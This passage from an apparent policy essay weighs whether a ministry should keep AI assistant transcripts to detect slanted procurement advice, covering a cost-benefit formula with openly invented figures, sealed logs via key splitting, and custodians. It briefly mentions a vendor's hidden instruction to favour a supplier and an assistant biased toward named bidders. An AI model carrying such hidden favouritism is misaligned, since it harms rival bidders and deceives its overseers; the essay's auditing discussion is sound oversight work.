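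Officials who stay on the ministry's system may ask less candid questions, and the questions they drop may be the most useful ones. In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. The effect could be smaller at a ministry, where most documents are already filed, or larger, because an official's manager knows who the official is.

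### What the records buy

The first benefit is deterrence. Suppose auditors read a random 300 of each quarter's 5,000 comparisons. Each chat has a 6% chance of being read, but an official who asks ten times for help in excluding a bidder has about a 46% chance of having at least one request read. An AI vendor that considers adding a hidden instruction to favour a supplier faces a similar risk if the log includes those instructions. Deterrence can't prevent bias that comes from unbalanced training data, although a provider may test its models more carefully if it knows that customers will check. Deterrence also depends on people knowing about the audits. The Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT to exclude a vendor even though the public could request the chats.

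Records can also help people harmed by a decision. If a court's AI assistant gives clerks slanted notes on bail, a stored transcript lets a defendant's lawyer see exactly what the clerk read and ask a judge to reconsider. Companies that lost bids for government contracts would benefit less, because none could show that an assistant's bias decided a particular award. They may also find out too late, since a company that challenges a US federal contract at the Government Accountability Office usually has only ten days from when it learned, or should have learned, of the grounds.

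The ministry itself could use the transcripts to correct some past decisions. In the earlier swap test example, the assistant picked whichever bid carried the supplier's name in 130 of 1,000 requests. Running the test on all 20,000 would identify about 2,600 contests in which the name seemed to matter. The ministry could have people rescore those bids with the names removed, starting with contracts due for renewal.

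Old logs may also become more informative as tools improve. The ministry could recheck last year's advice for a kind of slant nobody had thought to look for, just as Anthropic went back over its contractors' chats. This would work only if the test doesn't require a model the provider has withdrawn.

Most of these benefits remain unproven. No institution appears to have published a case of finding a slight, consistent slant in its own stored transcripts.

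### When keeping is worth it

An institution can compare the costs and benefits for each kind of transcript. Keeping them for a given period is worthwhile if:

p × d × B > s + q × L + c

On the left, p is the chance that the assistant has a slant that matters, d is the chance that the records let someone find and correct it, and B is the harm that correcting it would avoid. On the right, s is the cost of storage and auditing, q is the chance of a damaging disclosure, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the harm from lost candour and other effects on staff. Deterrence would add to the left side, but the formula omits it because nobody has measured it.

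Here is the calculation for one year of the ministry's transcripts:

| Assumption | Contract awards | Routine correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slant that matters (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of finding and correcting it (d) | 50% | 20% |
| Harm avoided (B) | $2.4 million | $50,000 |
| **Expected benefit** | **$60,000** | **$500** |
| Storage and auditing (s) | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of a damaging disclosure (q) | 1% | 1% |
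| Loss from a disclosure (L) | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Lost candour (c) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Expected cost** | **$40,000** | **$45,000** |

All of these inputs are invented. The $2.4 million assumes that the lean shifts 120 contracts a year, that each shift does $10,000 of harm, and that the lean would otherwise last two more years. Because the competing bids are equally good, most of that harm falls on the rival and on future competition rather than on the ministry. A slant is less likely to be found in correspondence because letters rarely contain a recommendation to count, and disclosure would do more harm because letters contain citizens' personal details.

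With these numbers, the ministry should keep the contract transcripts and delete the correspondence. The result for correspondence is hard to overturn, because the expected benefit of keeping it would be only $10,000 even if a slant were certain. But the ministry has to be careful about which letters it treats as routine. Letters that tell people whether they can appeal against a decision could do far more harm if the assistant consistently discouraged appeals.

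The result for contracts is less secure. It reverses if the chance of a slant is below about 3.3%, or if lost candour costs more than $30,000. That threshold works out to $75 for each of the 400 officials, perhaps two hours' work, and nobody has measured what lost candour actually costs.

Suppose a second year of storage raises the chance of finding and correcting a slant from 50% to 55%. The extra benefit is $6,000, while the added risk of disclosure costs $15,000. Unless the ministry can make the store safer, it should delete the contract transcripts after one year.

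Privacy advocates can fairly object to adding up all the risks and benefits into one total, because they fall on different people. The losing bidders and the public receive most of the benefit, while officials and the people named in the documents bear much of the risk, often without having agreed to it. Advocates can also point out that breaches and court orders have already shown the risks, while the main benefit is still hypothetical. Stored transcripts tend to be put to new uses, and a new manager or a judge may override a promise to use them only for audits, so advocates see deletion as the only protection that doesn't depend on everyone's future good behaviour.

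Supporters of long retention can answer that the lack of proven cases is to be expected if institutions delete the evidence or never look at it. People affected by a slant may not suspect anything for years, and by then a short retention period will have left only the institution's own account. The ministry has to keep the bids and the final contract anyway, so storing the assistant's comparison adds relatively little confidential material. A deleted log can't be recreated, so keeping it gives the ministry time to find out whether it is useful.

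The last two arguments are strong for contract awards but much weaker for correspondence, where a full set of chats could include drafts and personal details that no other file contains.

### Cheaper ways to keep evidence

One option is to set the retention period by the stakes of the decision. The ministry might keep chats about contracts above a certain value for a year and delete everything else after 30 days. The software should apply this rule automatically, based on the contract's value, because officials could otherwise label an awkward chat as routine. But a slant can also cause harm through thousands of small purchases, and this rule deletes the transcripts about those first. Keeping a random sample of them for longer would reduce that problem.

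Sealed logs allow longer storage with less everyday access. The ministry encrypts each transcript as the assistant produces it and divides the key among several holders, such as its internal auditors, the national audit office and a staff representative. A common method is to hide the key in the equation of a line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. The three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and recover the key from its value at x = 0. A holder with only one point can't tell which line through it is the right one. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

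Sealing would protect the ministry's officials from a curious manager and reduce the damage from a stolen disk. If it cut the yearly chance of a damaging disclosure from 1% to 0.2%, the disclosure cost of the second year of contract transcripts would fall from $15,000 to $3,000, and keeping them would be worthwhile after all. But a court could order two holders to cooperate, and the evidence would be lost if two of the three lost their shares. Auditors can't browse a sealed log for problems that nobody suspects, so the rules should require the holders to open a random sample every quarter.

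Auditors could instead send questions to the store and receive only totals. They might ask how often the assistant recommended the supplier in close contests, or run the name-swap test inside the store and get back the number of recommendations that changed. The system has to limit the answers or make them less precise, because anyone with totals for 40 officials and for 39 of them can subtract to find the last official's figure. Totals can be good evidence of a slant across the ministry, but they are of little use to a defendant or bidder who needs to see a particular exchange. Auditors also need to open some of the chats to check whether the labelling model has misread the recommendations.

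The dispute over ChatGPT's logs is a good argument for an independent custodian. OpenAI, the defendant, held the logs, removed identifying details, replaced missing chats in the sample and told the court what its systems could search. Even if every allegation against OpenAI is false, the plaintiffs had to rely heavily on its account. A national archive or audit office that received the ministry's transcripts each day could draw samples without asking the ministry, and would notice if the ministry later deleted its copy. It would still have only what the ministry sent, and might not know enough about ambulances to see that a delivery report was missing. A custodian that served twenty ministries would also be a more attractive target for hackers and litigants.

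Fixed deletion dates limit the risks of all these designs if the software deletes every transcript on schedule. Gaps that depend only on a chat's age are much less misleading than those that depend on its content. But the ministry loses evidence for late disputes and can't apply better tools to old advice. It could reduce this loss by keeping a random tenth of its comparisons for longer. That would leave 2,000 a year, well above the 430 needed for a swap test, which also requires the model to still be available. The transcript behind any particular contract would probably be gone, though. The schedule also needs an exception for lawsuits and investigations. A named person must approve each hold and set a date for reviewing it. Without these checks, a temporary order to keep everything can last much longer than anyone intended.
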